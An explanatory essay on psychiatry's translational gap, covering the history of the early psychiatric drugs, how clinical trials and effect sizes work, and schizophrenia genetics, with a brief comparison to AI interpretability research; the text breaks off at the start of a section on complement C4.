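# Psychiatry's translational gap and what it suggests about AI interpretability

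## The claim that neuroscience has not delivered psychiatric treatments

Psychiatric disorders such as depression, schizophrenia and bipolar disorder are common and often disabling, and medicine can only partly treat them. Existing drugs relieve many symptoms, but most descend from compounds whose benefits clinicians noticed by chance around the mid-twentieth century. Neuroscientists and geneticists have since learned a great deal about the brain, but little of it has led to new treatments. Researchers use the term *translation* for turning a scientific finding into an intervention that works in practice. A field has a *translational gap* when it has learned a lot but produced few working interventions from that knowledge. Some of the bluntest descriptions of psychiatry's gap come from people who spent years running the research.

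### What the former directors said

Thomas Insel, a psychiatrist and neuroscientist, directed the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), which funds research on mental illness, from 2002 to 2015. In 2017 he told *Wired* that he had spent 13 years pushing the neuroscience and genetics of mental disorders, and that this had produced "lots of really cool papers" for about $20 billion. He did not think it had "moved the needle" on suicide, hospitalisation or recovery. *Mental Health at NIH*, Good Science Project's critical history of the institute, reproduces the remark. In his 2022 book *Healing*, Insel wrote that he should have helped to "bend the curves for death and disability" and hadn't, according to a news article that the Center for Genetics and Society excerpted.

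Insel's $20 billion is roughly everything NIMH spent during his tenure, including large clinical trials of existing medicines, though people often repeat it as the amount spent on neuroscience alone. Boston University's *The Science Guy*, a profile from late in his tenure, puts the institute's yearly budget at $1.4 billion, which comes to about $18 billion over thirteen years. Undark's *Book Review* (2022) says more carefully that "the bulk" of the money went to neuroscience and genomics.

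Insel dates his change of mind to a talk he gave to patients' families in 2015. As he recalled in Michigan Public's *In 'Healing,' a doctor calls for an overhaul* (2022), he was presenting stem cell studies of schizophrenia and maps of genetic variants in autism when a man stood up at the back. The man's 23-year-old son had schizophrenia and had been in hospital five times and in jail three times. "Our house is on fire", the father said, and Insel was talking about "the chemistry of the paint". Insel left NIMH that year. According to Undark, he still regrets none of his funding decisions, but he is disappointed that he never got a biomarker for depression (an objective measurement that could diagnose it or track its treatment) or a molecular target for schizophrenia. He also has commercial interests in other approaches. He co-founded the digital health company Mindstrong Health, according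 to Penguin Random House's *Healing* page, and Scientific American's *Thomas R. Insel* page lists him as an adviser to Compass Pathways, which develops psychedelic treatment.

Steven Hyman, who directed NIMH before Insel, had made a more specific complaint earlier. *Pathways to new drug discovery in neuropsychiatry* quotes his 2012 statement that drug discovery for schizophrenia, bipolar disorder, depression and common forms of autism was "at a near standstill", and major companies were leaving the field. Hyman (2013), in *Psychiatric Drug Development*, reported that GlaxoSmithKline had closed its psychiatric laboratories, Pfizer had cut its programmes and AstraZeneca had ended its internal research, even though psychiatric drugs had been among the industry's most profitable products. Antidepressants still worked by altering levels of serotonin or norepinephrine, two of the chemical messengers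 between nerve cells, as imipramine had in 1957. Antipsychotics still blocked one type of dopamine receptor, as chlorpromazine had in 1950. Hyman called for more basic science and put most of his hope in genetics.

Paul and Potter (2023), in *Finding new and better treatments for psychiatric disorders*, judged most current drugs for schizophrenia, mood disorders and anxiety "arguably no more effective" than the first generation of drugs from more than 50 years earlier. Steven Paul is a former scientific director of NIMH, and William Potter also did research there before working in industry. Paul had a stake in the question because he was at Karuna Therapeutics, which was then developing an antipsychotic with a new mechanism and could benefit from a bleak account of the older drugs. He and Potter present the new drug as a reason for optimism. However, Hyman had described the same stagnation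 ten years earlier, so the bleak account does not rest on Paul's word alone.

### From a finding to a drug

A drug developer usually starts from a *target*, the molecule or brain site on which the treatment should act. Neuroscience was supposed to give psychiatry better targets, and researchers hoped to find them mainly with three kinds of tools. Brain imaging measures the structure, chemistry or activity of the living brain from outside the skull. Genetic studies compare the DNA of people with and without a disorder to find variants that raise the risk. Circuit manipulation switches chosen groups of connected neurons on or off to see what changes, using light in laboratory animals and electrodes or magnetic pulses in people.

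Suppose such work points to a receptor. According to Hyman, academic laboratories gather evidence that the receptor matters in the disease, and if it is convincing, the field calls the receptor a validated target. Company chemists then look for a compound that binds to the receptor and modify it until a version has the desired effect, isn't too toxic, survives absorption into the body and can enter the brain. Next, researchers test the compound in animals, checking for toxicity and for changes in behaviour that might predict a benefit in patients. One test for antidepressants measured how long a rat kept swimming in cold water, because imipramine made rats swim for longer. Hyman notes that nobody ever showed this to be a model of human depression.

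A compound that passes is then tested in people. In phase 1, a small group, often of healthy volunteers, takes it so that researchers can learn which doses are safe. In phase 2, researchers give it to a larger group of patients and look for early signs of benefit. In phase 3, they run a large trial to confirm the benefit, randomly assigning patients to receive the drug or to receive a placebo or an older treatment. The company then submits the results to a regulator, such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States, which decides whether to approve the drug for sale.

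*Repurposing Drugs via Network Analysis* gives 13 to 15 years as the usual time for the whole process. On that schedule, a target discovered in 2008, midway through Insel's tenure, would have led to an approved drug between 2021 and 2023. When Insel gave his verdict in 2017, it was therefore too early to judge much of his own spending. The delay is a much weaker excuse for the neuroscience of the 1980s and 1990s.

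### What a trial can show

A drug can fail in phase 2 because the idea behind it is wrong. It can also fail because the dose was too low, or too little of the drug entered the brain, for it to act sufficiently on its target. To tell these apart, researchers need evidence of *target engagement*, meaning that the treatment acted on its target in the living brain, whether or not symptoms improved. They can inject a radioactive tracer and use a positron emission tomography (PET) scanner to estimate what share of the receptors the drug occupies or, less directly, measure a change in brain activity. Paul and Potter say there was little such evidence for most of the novel drugs that reached trials. Researchers therefore learned almost nothing from many of those failures about the hypotheses behind the drugs.

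A trial succeeds or fails on its *primary endpoint*, such as the change in a depression score after six weeks. Researchers choose this outcome in advance because a trial measures many outcomes, and some will look good by luck. With 20 independent outcomes and the customary 5% threshold for each, a useless drug has about a 64% chance of appearing to work on at least one.

Patients on placebo also improve, often a lot. This *placebo response* includes the effect of expecting to get better, but also ordinary recovery and improvement that occurs because people tend to enter trials when they feel at their worst. Researchers therefore judge a treatment by how much more patients improve on it than on placebo. Because trials use different rating scales, reviewers divide this difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual patients vary, to get a *standardised effect size*.

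Take an invented trial in which scores on a depression scale fall by 10 points on the drug and by 7 on placebo, with a standard deviation of 8 points. The effect size is

$$\frac{10-7}{8} = 0.375.$$

If the scores follow a bell curve, the average patient on the drug has done better than about 65% of those on placebo. That is a real benefit, but the trial needs about 112 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If the placebo group instead improves by 8 points while the drug group still improves by 10, the effect size drops to 0.25 and the trial needs about 250 patients in each group. These numbers are plausible, since Paul and Potter report that in most studies the placebo response is 60 to 80% of the response to the active drug. They blame large and variable placebo responses for very expensive trials that nobody could interpret.

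### Three claims that people run together

"Neuroscience has not delivered" can mean that there are few drugs with new mechanisms, that newer drugs work no better than old ones, or that the population is no healthier. Any one of these could be true without the others. A drug with a new mechanism may be no more effective than older ones, and a much better drug may not change national health statistics if few people get it.

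One can test the claim about mechanisms by sorting the approved drugs by *mechanism of action*, the molecular effect through which each works, and looking for any without a precedent. For most of the period, there are few. Baldessarini (2014), in *The Impact of Psychopharmacology on Contemporary Psychiatry*, observes that by the end of the 1950s doctors already had at least one member of every major class of psychiatric drug in current use. But some versions of the claim go too far. In 2021, *Functional patient-derived cellular models for neuropsychiatric drug discovery* still stated that no fundamentally new mechanism had emerged for over two decades, although the FDA had approved esketamine for depression and brexanolone for postpartum depression in 2019. Paul and Potter count both as mechanistically new. Approval counts are weaker evidence because they also depend on how many companies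 were still trying to develop psychiatric drugs. *Repurposing Drugs via Network Analysis* reports that only 2 of the 101 new drugs that the FDA approved in 2019 and 2020 were for psychiatric disorders.

Judging whether newer drugs work better requires a different kind of evidence, ideally randomised trials that compare an old drug with a new one in similar patients, using the same scale. Comparing effect sizes from an old review and a recent one is not a reliable substitute, because the reviews may use different methods. *More Treatment, but Not Less Anxiety and Mood Disorders* cites a 2014 review of meta-analyses that found an overall effect size of 0.50 for psychotherapies and medications, and a 2022 review that found 0.34 for psychotherapies and 0.36 for medications. The lower figures probably reflect stricter methods rather than a decline in the treatments. The later review included only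 randomised trials with a placebo or usual-care group, and it formally assessed the quality of the studies.

Hyman states that the newest antidepressants are no more effective than imipramine, and that antipsychotics are about as effective as chlorpromazine. His one exception is clozapine, which itself dates from the 1960s. He and Paul and Potter agree that safety and side effects have improved, which matters because an overdose of the early antidepressants could kill. *Is the efficacy of psychopharmacological drugs comparable to the efficacy of general medicine medication?* summarises a review by Stefan Leucht and colleagues, who compared 94 meta-analyses across 20 medical diseases and 8 psychiatric disorders. Psychiatric drugs generally did no worse than most others. Some general medicines did far better, such as proton pump inhibitors for reflux disease, with an effect size of 1.39, but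 aspirin for preventing further heart attacks and strokes had an effect size of only 0.12. The complaint is that psychiatric drugs were moderately effective from the start and have not become more so.

The claim Insel actually made was about population health, and the raw facts support it. In a passage of *Healing* reproduced by the Good Science Project, he writes that the US suicide rate rose by 33% while scientists studied its risk factors, and that people with schizophrenia were still dying 20 years early. The evidence here consists of death records, hospital admissions and surveys of how many people are ill. Connecting any of it to neuroscience is hard, because a treatment lowers the suicide rate only if it reaches the people at risk and they keep taking it. Even then, unemployment or easier access to lethal means can push the rate back up.

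Insel's interpretation of the figures has shifted. In *Insel Looks to Transformation of Diagnostics, Therapeutics* (Psychiatric News, 2014), he argued that more people were getting treatment without better outcomes, so the treatments themselves might be inadequate. By 2022 he was emphasizing that the United States has treatments that work but its health system fails to deliver them. Torrey, in *The Uphill Path to Mental Health*, agrees with him on this, though he disputes Insel's view of NIMH's role. If they are right, the suicide rate is mostly evidence about clinics, insurance and housing.

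Psychotherapy is a useful comparison because it owes little to brain scanners or gene sequencing. Cuijpers (2026), in *Efficacy of psychotherapies for mental disorders*, draws on more than 1,000 randomised trials and finds that psychotherapies work for many disorders, yet the share of the population with a mental disorder has not declined. He adds that evidence-based care of every kind could remove only about 40% of the total burden of disease. National trends can therefore stay flat or worsen even when effective treatments exist, whatever their origin. So Insel's statement, though the most quoted, is the weakest evidence that neuroscience failed to produce treatments. The drug-by-drug record that Hyman, Paul and Potter describe is much stronger evidence.

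Some people see a parallel in *interpretability*, the study of a trained AI model's internal computations in order to explain, predict or change its behaviour. Training, rather than an engineer, sets the billions of numbers inside a model, and nobody can tell why it gives a particular answer just by reading them. Researchers therefore record activity inside the network, look for connected components that carry out some function (called circuits, as in neuroscience), and disturb them to see how the model's behaviour changes. These methods resemble recording from and stimulating a brain closely enough to raise the same worry, that the field might accumulate detailed descriptions but few ways to make models safer. However, an interpretability researcher with full access to a model can read and alter every value in it and repeat the same experiment as often as she likes, which no neuroscientist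 can do with a patient.

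## The first psychiatric drugs and how they were found

Between 1949 and 1957, doctors reported that lithium relieved mania, chlorpromazine relieved psychosis, and iproniazid and imipramine relieved depression. In mania, people become extremely energetic and excited, often recklessly so, and in psychosis they hallucinate or hold delusions. Hospitals had few other treatments to offer these patients. *Antipsychotic drugs at 75* (Lyman and McCutcheon, 2025) describes how psychiatrists sedated them, put them into comas with insulin, severed connections in their frontal lobes or set off seizures with an electric current. The seizure treatment, electroconvulsive therapy (ECT), works and is still used.

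### Lithium

John Cade, an Australian psychiatrist, thought that mania might come from too much of some normal body substance, much as the symptoms of an overactive thyroid come from too much hormone. If so, the surplus should turn up in the urine, and he tested for it by its toxicity. Working in an unused hospital kitchen near Melbourne, he injected patients' urine into the abdomens of guinea pigs, as Fountoulakis (2025) recounts in *The Rise of a Legend*. Urine from manic patients killed the animals at doses as low as 0.25 millilitres per 30 grams of body weight, whereas urine from anyone else took at least 0.75. Fountoulakis thinks Cade was mistaken about this difference.

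Urea, a waste product in urine, killed the animals in the same way, but manic patients had no more of it than other people. Cade therefore suspected that something else was making the urea more toxic, and he wanted to test uric acid. Uric acid barely dissolves in water, so he used its most soluble salt, lithium urate. To his surprise, the lithium urate made the urea less toxic. Lithium carbonate, which contains no uric acid, also protected the animals. Guinea pigs that received lithium became lethargic for an hour or two.

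The lethargy was probably an early sign of lithium poisoning, since later investigators could reproduce it only with toxic doses. Cade took it for a calming effect. He admitted in his 1949 paper, quoted in Schioldann's *History of the Introduction of Lithium into Medicine and Psychiatry*, that it might seem "a long distance from lethargy in guinea pigs to the excitement of psychotics".

Cade took lithium himself for two weeks and then gave it to ten patients with mania. He reported that all ten improved quickly, and five, most of whom had been in and out of hospital for years, went home. He had no control group. Schioldann notes that his best evidence was that symptoms came back when patients stopped taking the drug. Patients with schizophrenia did not fundamentally improve, although some became calmer, and severely depressed patients did not change.

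Cade's first patient died of lithium poisoning in May 1950, and Cade gave up the drug. Edward Trautner and Charles Noack, also in Melbourne, made it usable by measuring the lithium in patients' blood and adjusting the dose. None of their 100 patients died, and all but one of the more than 30 with mania improved. In Denmark, Schou, Juel-Nielsen and colleagues (1954) published *The Treatment of Manic Psychoses by the Administration of Lithium Salts*, the first controlled study of lithium in mania. They assigned patients to lithium or placebo by coin flip and alternated the treatments every two weeks. The FDA did not approve lithium until 1970, partly because companies could not patent it and so were not keen to apply.

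Doctors had already prescribed lithium in the nineteenth century for gout, because it dissolves uric acid in a dish, and for mental disorders that they blamed on "brain gout". According to Fountoulakis, the Danish physician Carl Lange treated recurrent depression in the 1880s with doses close to modern ones and reported good results. Doctors abandoned the treatment when they stopped believing in brain gout.

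### Chlorpromazine, iproniazid and imipramine

Chlorpromazine came out of a failed search for a malaria drug. Chemists at the French company Rhône-Poulenc started from phenothiazines, compounds used in the dye industry. None of their products worked well against malaria, but some were good antihistamines with a strong sedative effect. Henri Laborit, a navy surgeon, added one of them to a mixture he gave patients to reduce the shock of surgery. Looking for something more potent, he tried chlorpromazine, which Paul Charpentier had synthesised in 1950. Laborit's patients stayed conscious but lost interest in their surroundings. In February 1952, he and two colleagues suggested in print that psychiatrists might find a use for the drug.

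*The Large Action of Chlorpromazine* describes a trial in Paris in December 1951, in which two psychiatrists gave the drug to patients with hallucinations and saw improvement. Jean Delay and Pierre Deniker ran the better-known trials at the Sainte-Anne hospital. Kelly, Ahmed and colleagues (2021), in *The Quest for Psychiatric Advancement through Theory, beyond Serendipity*, report that Delay and Deniker wanted to see whether chlorpromazine could calm agitated patients by putting them into "artificial hibernation". In 1952 the two men described 38 patients in excited states. *Magic Bullets for Mental Disorders* points out that they and other early prescribers stressed emotional indifference. Psychiatrists only later came to think that chlorpromazine acts specifically on psychosis.

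Iproniazid began as a tuberculosis drug. According to Paul's *The Curious History of Drug Discovery in Psychiatry* (2021), drug makers had bought cheap hydrazine left over from Germany's V2 rocket fuel and made tuberculosis drugs from it. Patients in the sanatoria became more cheerful, ate more and slept better. The psychiatrist Nathan Kline then gave the drug to people with depression, who improved markedly. Paul's slides identify the drug as isoniazid, the parent compound, but Baldessarini and most other accounts identify it as iproniazid, a close chemical relative. Iproniazid went on sale as an antidepressant in 1958, and its maker withdrew it in 1961 because it damaged the liver.

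The Swiss company Geigy had a compound, then called G 22355 and later imipramine, with the same side chain as chlorpromazine. Because of this similarity, Geigy asked Roland Kuhn, a psychiatrist at the Münsterlingen asylum, in 1952 to test it on patients with schizophrenia. Helmchen (2022), in *Alltägliche Grenzüberschreitungen* ("Everyday Transgressions"), reports that the compound did not act like chlorpromazine. After a few days some patients, especially those who were also depressed, became restless or mildly manic. Kuhn and Geigy's staff discussed this disappointing result at length, and in 1955 Kuhn began giving the compound to patients whose main problem was depression. The first three improved dramatically, and symptoms eased clearly in about two thirds of the 40 he went on to treat. He published in 1957, and from 1960 other investigators confirmed the effect in increasingly well-controlled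 trials.

### Theories inferred from the drugs

Doctors prescribed most of these drugs long before anyone knew how they worked. Paul puts the usual delay between a drug's introduction and the discovery of its mechanism at 10 to 20 years. According to *Application of Antipsychotic Drugs in Mood Disorders*, Swedish pharmacologists proposed a link between chlorpromazine and dopamine in 1963, eleven years after Delay's first report. Researchers did not show until the mid-1970s that the more tightly an antipsychotic binds to the D2 dopamine receptor, the lower the dose patients need. Tranquillisers of the Valium family reached the market in 1960 and had no known target for more than 15 years. Paul still lists several candidate mechanisms for lithium.

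Once pharmacologists knew what a drug did, they reasoned backwards to the cause of the disease. Chlorpromazine blocks dopamine and relieves psychosis, so perhaps psychosis comes from too much dopamine. Iproniazid slows the breakdown of *monoamines* (serotonin, norepinephrine and related messengers), and imipramine stops nerve cells from reabsorbing them, so perhaps depression comes from a shortage of monoamines. But a drug can relieve a symptom without acting on its cause. Baldessarini calls these theories "pharmacocentric" and compares them to trying to discover the pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia, by studying how willow bark lowers a fever.

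A theory reached this way may still be true, but it needs evidence other than the drug's effect, and the dopamine theory has some. Lyman and McCutcheon describe PET studies in which people with psychosis who had never taken an antipsychotic had more dopamine activity than healthy people in the striatum, a region deep in the brain. Patients with schizophrenia who had higher activity also tended to have worse hallucinations and delusions. Baldessarini's comparison is therefore too harsh on the dopamine theory, though it fits the depression theory well. From the early 1970s, researchers spent almost two decades measuring monoamines and their breakdown products in patients' blood, urine, spinal fluid and brain tissue, hoping to identify biochemical subgroups. Paul and Potter report that many small studies had positive results, but none was reproducible enough to guide a new treatment.

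### Animal tests that select for similar drugs

Suppose a company wants a new antidepressant but does not know what causes depression. It cannot give rats the disease, so it picks a behaviour that imipramine changes, as in the cold-water swimming test. It checks that other antidepressants also change the behaviour, then screens new compounds and keeps those with the same effect. But the drugs used to check the test all act on monoamines, so the test may detect an action on monoamines rather than relief of depression. A compound that would help patients in some other way can fail the test, and the company will drop it before any patient tries it. Paul and Potter conclude that such tests are mostly good for finding "me too" versions of existing drugs.

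The same reasoning could mislead people even when the evidence came from patients, as happened with clozapine, an antipsychotic that the Swiss company Wander synthesised in the late 1950s. Every antipsychotic then in use caused stiffness, tremor and other movement problems. Because clozapine did not, observers took it to be weak, according to Becker, Seeman and colleagues (2015) in *What can triumphs and tribulations from Alzheimer's disease drug research tell us*. The movement problems were a side effect of blocking too many D2 receptors. Imaging studies later found that most antipsychotics work when they occupy 60 to 80% of these receptors and cause movement problems above that. Clozapine works at lower occupancy and is the most effective antipsychotic known.

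### What newer drugs improved

Some developers skipped tests of animal behaviour and selected drugs directly for a molecular action. In the early 1970s, a team at Eli Lilly wanted a drug with imipramine's effect on serotonin but without its toxicity to the heart and several other side effects. *Did Serendipity Contribute to the Discovery of New Antidepressant Drugs?* (López-Muñoz, D’Ocón and colleagues, 2025) describes how the chemists started from an antihistamine that also blocked the reabsorption of monoamines. They made 55 compounds and in 1972 picked out fluoxetine as the most potent and selective for serotonin. The FDA approved it in 1987 as Prozac, and it became the model for the *selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors* (SSRIs). According to Paul, fluoxetine had little effect in its first tests, in psychosis and severe depression, but later helped outpatients with milder symptoms.

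SSRIs are easier to tolerate than imipramine and much safer in overdose, but they are no more effective. Paul puts the effect size of current antidepressants at about 0.3, slightly below the 0.36 that the 2022 review found for psychiatric medications in general. The older drugs may work better in severe depression, since Paul and Potter cite studies of inpatients in which tricyclics, the family that began with imipramine, outperformed SSRIs.

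The history of antipsychotics is similar. After clozapine, companies developed a set of "atypical" antipsychotics, such as risperidone and olanzapine, and promoted them as an advance on the older drugs. Becker and colleagues point to CATIE, a large trial that found newer antipsychotics had no advantage in efficacy over an older one. Lyman and McCutcheon reach the same conclusion about every atypical except clozapine. They add that the atypicals' reputation for causing fewer movement problems seems largely to reflect differences in dosing. Many of these drugs also cause weight gain and other metabolic problems.

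Aripiprazole is a better example of progress, and it came from reasoning about mechanism. Arvid Carlsson, the pharmacologist who had linked chlorpromazine to dopamine, suggested in 1983 that a drug that weakly activated dopamine receptors would dampen dopamine signalling where there was too much and raise it where there was too little. Chemists at the Japanese company Otsuka pursued the idea, and the FDA approved aripiprazole in 2002. It causes fewer movement and metabolic side effects than older drugs, though it is slightly less effective overall. Cariprazine, a later drug of the same type, is the only one that has convincingly outperformed another antipsychotic on *negative symptoms*, the loss of motivation and emotional expression that often disables people with schizophrenia.

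### Clozapine, ketamine and psychedelics

Wander's chemists had modelled clozapine on imipramine and expected an antidepressant. It sedated animals instead, so researchers tried it for psychosis, where it worked. In the mid-1970s, 16 patients in Finland developed agranulocytosis, a severe drop in white blood cells, and eight of them died. The company stopped its trials but kept supplying the drug to trial patients who were doing well on it. Those patients did so well that American investigators demanded a new trial in patients whom other antipsychotics had failed to help. In that trial, published in 1988, clozapine was clearly better than chlorpromazine. The FDA approved it in 1989, on condition that doctors monitor patients' blood.

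Clozapine, the one antipsychotic Hyman exempted from his verdict on efficacy, does not fit the dopamine theory well. It binds only weakly to D2 receptors and also acts on many receptors for other messengers. Pharmacologists have studied it intensively for decades, and Becker and colleagues write that this has produced many clues but no real answers. Companies have designed drugs to resemble it, but none has matched it in patients who do not respond to other treatment.

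Ketamine, an anaesthetic first made in 1962, blocks a receptor for glutamate, the messenger that excites most nerve cells in the brain. Its effect on mood was discovered unexpectedly, though accounts differ on how. Paul and Potter say that it lifted the mood of some patients with schizophrenia while making their psychosis worse. López-Muñoz and colleagues trace the discovery to people who used ketamine illegally. In 2019 the FDA approved esketamine, one of ketamine's two mirror-image forms, for depression that had not responded to other drugs. In another recent case, xanomeline unexpectedly relieved psychosis in an Alzheimer's trial.

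Paul and Potter also describe the antidepressant effect of psychedelic drugs, such as psilocybin and LSD, as an accidental finding. That description doesn't fit well, because in the studies they cite, researchers gave the drugs to dying cancer patients to relieve anxiety and depression. The patients also knew what they were taking, so their expectations may explain part of the improvement. In 2023 both drugs were still in trials for major depression.

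### How much was chance?

Horace Walpole coined the word *serendipity* in 1754 for discoveries that people make "by accidents and sagacity", according to *Psychotropic Medications for Non-Psychiatric Conditions*. López-Muñoz and colleagues have tried to apply the idea systematically by reading the original papers on each drug and asking whether chance played a part in its first discovery, in the later finding of its psychiatric use, in both or in neither. Of 20 newer antidepressants, they judge that 18 involved no chance. The exceptions are esketamine and moclobemide. Chemists made moclobemide as a cholesterol drug before noticing that it acted on the same enzyme as iproniazid. The same researchers had earlier found that chance influenced the discovery of most of the psychiatric drugs of the 1950s.

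The figure of 18 out of 20 is less impressive than it sounds because the planning, though real, started from a mechanism that came from earlier observation. Fluoxetine counts as fully planned, but Lilly's chemists targeted serotonin because imipramine acted on it, and Kuhn had learned what imipramine did by watching patients. Most of the others also raise monoamine levels or mimic the effects of monoamines.

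But the discoveries of the 1950s involved more planning than the usual story suggests. Cade was investigating the cause of mania when he came across lithium, and Delay and Deniker were looking for a way to calm agitated patients. Geigy's employees said that imipramine was discovered by chance, which offended Kuhn. He had been interested in a drug for depression since the late 1940s, because opium and ECT both relieved it, which suggested to him that a chemical could too. He credited his discovery to close observation of individual patients. Kuhn had an obvious interest in saying so, but the sequence of events partly supports him. Geigy chose the compound because it resembled chlorpromazine, but the decision to test it in depression, after patients with schizophrenia had reacted oddly to it, was deliberate.

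These men also had many compounds to try. The dye, antihistamine and tuberculosis programmes had left companies with many new chemicals, and psychiatrists could give them to patients with few formalities. Most attempts failed. Kuhn had tested a different antihistamine for Geigy as a sleeping drug in 1950 and abandoned it, and after lithium Cade tried salts of rubidium, cerium and strontium without success. When doctors try enough compounds and watch their patients closely, a few successes do not require much luck. Nobody can say exactly how much, because histories of successful drugs rarely count the failures. None of the four early drugs was derived from a correct understanding of the disease, but "clinical observation" describes their origin better than "chance" does.

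Loose rules also helped researchers find these drugs. *The ethics of clinical innovation in psychopharmacology* argues that Cade probably could not have tested lithium today, because he would not have had enough animal data to justify giving it to people, and that the harm of missing such drugs deserves weight. But lithium became a safe treatment only after Trautner and Noack had monitored it far more carefully than Cade did, and Cade never properly reported that lithium had killed his first patient. At Münsterlingen, staff sometimes disguised the test drugs and occasionally threatened patients with injections. Helmchen, who took part in early drug trials, argues that practice there was probably typical of the 1950s and 1960s. The hospital's earliest surviving consent forms date from 1987.

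## Schizophrenia genetics and the search for drug targets

Genetics let psychiatrists look for the causes of a disease without starting from a drug that happened to relieve it. Schizophrenia was an obvious candidate because it runs strongly in families. Studies of twins and other relatives estimate that genetic differences account for 60 to 80% of the variation in risk between people, a share called *heritability*. Paul and Potter recall that many researchers, themselves included, expected to find genes with large effects quickly and then design drugs to correct whatever those genes had disrupted. Geneticists have since found hundreds of places in the genome that affect the risk of schizophrenia, but none of these discoveries has yet led to an approved drug.

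### Candidate genes

At first, reading DNA was expensive, so researchers tested one gene at a time and chose genes that already seemed relevant. *COMT*, which carries the instructions for an enzyme that breaks down dopamine, was a favourite. A team typically compared how often one version of the gene occurred in a few hundred patients and a few hundred healthy people.

*The Genetics of Schizophrenia*, a 2005 review, listed 12 possible risk genes, many of them reported in leading journals. It called the evidence for several of them encouraging but insufficient. Many studies were small and tested only one of the hundreds of variants in a gene. The review concluded that the most studied *COMT* variant probably had nothing to do with schizophrenia.

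*A Genome-Wide Investigation of SNPs and CNVs in Schizophrenia* (2009) retested 25 candidate genes in 879 patients and 864 controls. The *COMT* variant had a p-value of 0.94, so the two groups barely differed at that variant. The best of 45 variants in *NOS1AP*, another candidate, had a p-value of 0.033, but this was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

*Schizophrenia genetics comes to translation* (Domenici, 2017) points out that most of the old candidate genes were missing from the results of later, much larger studies. The early samples were far too small to detect effects of the size that common variants have. Many of the positive findings were therefore probably flukes, and journals were more willing to publish positive results than negative ones.

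### How a genome-wide association study works

A *genome-wide association study* (GWAS) tests variants across the whole genome without guessing beforehand which genes matter. Researchers collect DNA from thousands of people with a disorder and thousands without it. A chip reads several hundred thousand positions where people commonly differ by a single letter. Software then fills in millions more from reference genomes, which works because people tend to inherit neighbouring variants together. At each position, the researchers check whether one version is more common in patients. They also adjust for ancestry, because if the patients included more people from one population, any variant common in that population would look like a cause of schizophrenia.

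With so many tests, the customary 5% threshold would produce about 380,000 false positives among the 7.6 million variants in the largest study described below. Geneticists instead require a p-value below 5 × 10⁻⁸, which is 5% divided by a million, roughly the number of independent common variants in the genome.

They usually report the strength of an association as an *odds ratio*. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and the odds ratio is the factor by which a variant multiplies them. Suppose that people without a variant have a 1% risk of schizophrenia, and that the variant has an odds ratio of 1.1. The odds for someone who carries it are

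$$\frac{0.01}{0.99}\times 1.1 \approx 0.0111,$$

which corresponds to a risk of

$$\frac{0.0111}{1+0.0111} \approx 0.011.$$

The variant thus raises the risk from 1% to about 1.1%. Out of 10,000 carriers, 110 would develop schizophrenia instead of 100.

Detecting such a small effect takes an enormous sample. Suppose that 30% of the gene copies in healthy people are the risky version. Among patients the figure would be about 32%. In a study the size of the 2009 one, that gap is only 1.3 times the typical chance fluctuation, so nobody could distinguish it from noise. With 67,390 patients and 94,015 controls, it is about 12 times the typical fluctuation, and the genome-wide threshold is about 5.5 times.

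Those two numbers come from the core sample of *Mapping genomic loci implicates genes and synaptic biology in schizophrenia* (Trubetskoy and colleagues, 2022). In 2014 the same international consortium had reported 108 *loci*, or regions of the genome, associated with schizophrenia. By 2022 it had data on up to 76,755 patients and 243,649 controls and had identified 287 loci. According to *Whole-exome sequencing analysis identifies risk genes for schizophrenia*, the average odds ratio at these loci is 1.06 and the largest is 1.23, so the variant in the worked example would be stronger than average.

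These results have held up, unlike those for the candidate genes. Of the 128 separate associations that the consortium reported in 2014, only one has lost its support, although the two samples overlap. The effects of the leading variants, as a group, also went in the same direction in an independent Icelandic sample. Researchers now know, as they did not twenty years ago, that the associations are concentrated in genes that are active in neurons, especially genes for *synapses*, the junctions through which neurons communicate.

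But schizophrenia is also extremely *polygenic*, meaning that very many variants contribute, most of them only slightly. In narcolepsy, by contrast, the loss of one brain messenger explains most cases, so drug designers know what to replace. Adding up someone's schizophrenia variants gives a *polygenic risk score*. Trubetskoy and colleagues found that people in the top 1% of scores had about 5.6 times the odds of having schizophrenia as everyone else. If the starting risk is 1%, theirs is roughly 5%, so about 95% of them would never develop schizophrenia. The researchers conclude that the score is not good enough to predict a diagnosis in the general population.

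### From a locus to a target

A locus is a stretch of DNA that often contains several genes. Neighbouring variants are usually inherited together, so many of them show nearly the same association, though only one or two may have any effect. Geneticists use a statistical method called *fine-mapping* to estimate which variants are most likely responsible. Trubetskoy and colleagues could apply it to 249 regions, but they narrowed the candidates to five or fewer variants in only 33 of them, and to a single variant in nine. One of those nine variants is inside a gene for a calcium pump, in a locus with 25 genes.

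Even a single variant does not always identify the gene it affects. Most associated variants lie outside protein-coding sequences and probably act by raising or lowering the activity of a gene, which may not be the nearest one. Trubetskoy and colleagues combined fine-mapping with data on gene activity to identify 120 likely genes. The evidence for only 16 of these included a probable causal variant in the gene's protein-coding sequence or the untranslated regions beside it. *Whole-exome sequencing analysis identifies risk genes for schizophrenia* states that few of the genes can be considered definitively implicated.

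A chemist also needs to know the direction of the effect. If the risk variant makes a protein too active, a drug should block the protein, and if it makes the protein too scarce, a drug should boost it. One of the 120 genes is *ACE*, which encodes an enzyme that some widely used blood-pressure drugs inhibit. The genetic data link schizophrenia to lower *ACE* activity. If that link is causal, using those drugs to treat schizophrenia would lower the enzyme's activity when a treatment should raise it.

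The genetic associations with schizophrenia involve both excitatory and inhibitory neurons in almost every brain region tested. Trubetskoy and colleagues infer that the abnormality is not confined to a few structures. This fits the wide range of symptoms, but it gives drug developers no particular cell type or circuit to target.

The hardest question may be when the gene acts. If a variant alters how the brain develops before birth or during adolescence, correcting the protein at age 25 may achieve nothing. Paul and Potter raise this problem even for genes whose proteins would be easy to drug. A GWAS cannot show when a gene acts, because the variant is present from conception and the study records only who became ill.

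### Complement C4

Researchers have carried one locus through nearly all of these steps. The strongest association in the early large studies lay in the major histocompatibility complex, a region on chromosome 6 packed with hundreds of genes, many of them involved in immunity. People inherit long blocks of this region intact, which makes fine-mapping so difficult that Trubetskoy and colleagues excluded the region from their fine-mapping analysis.

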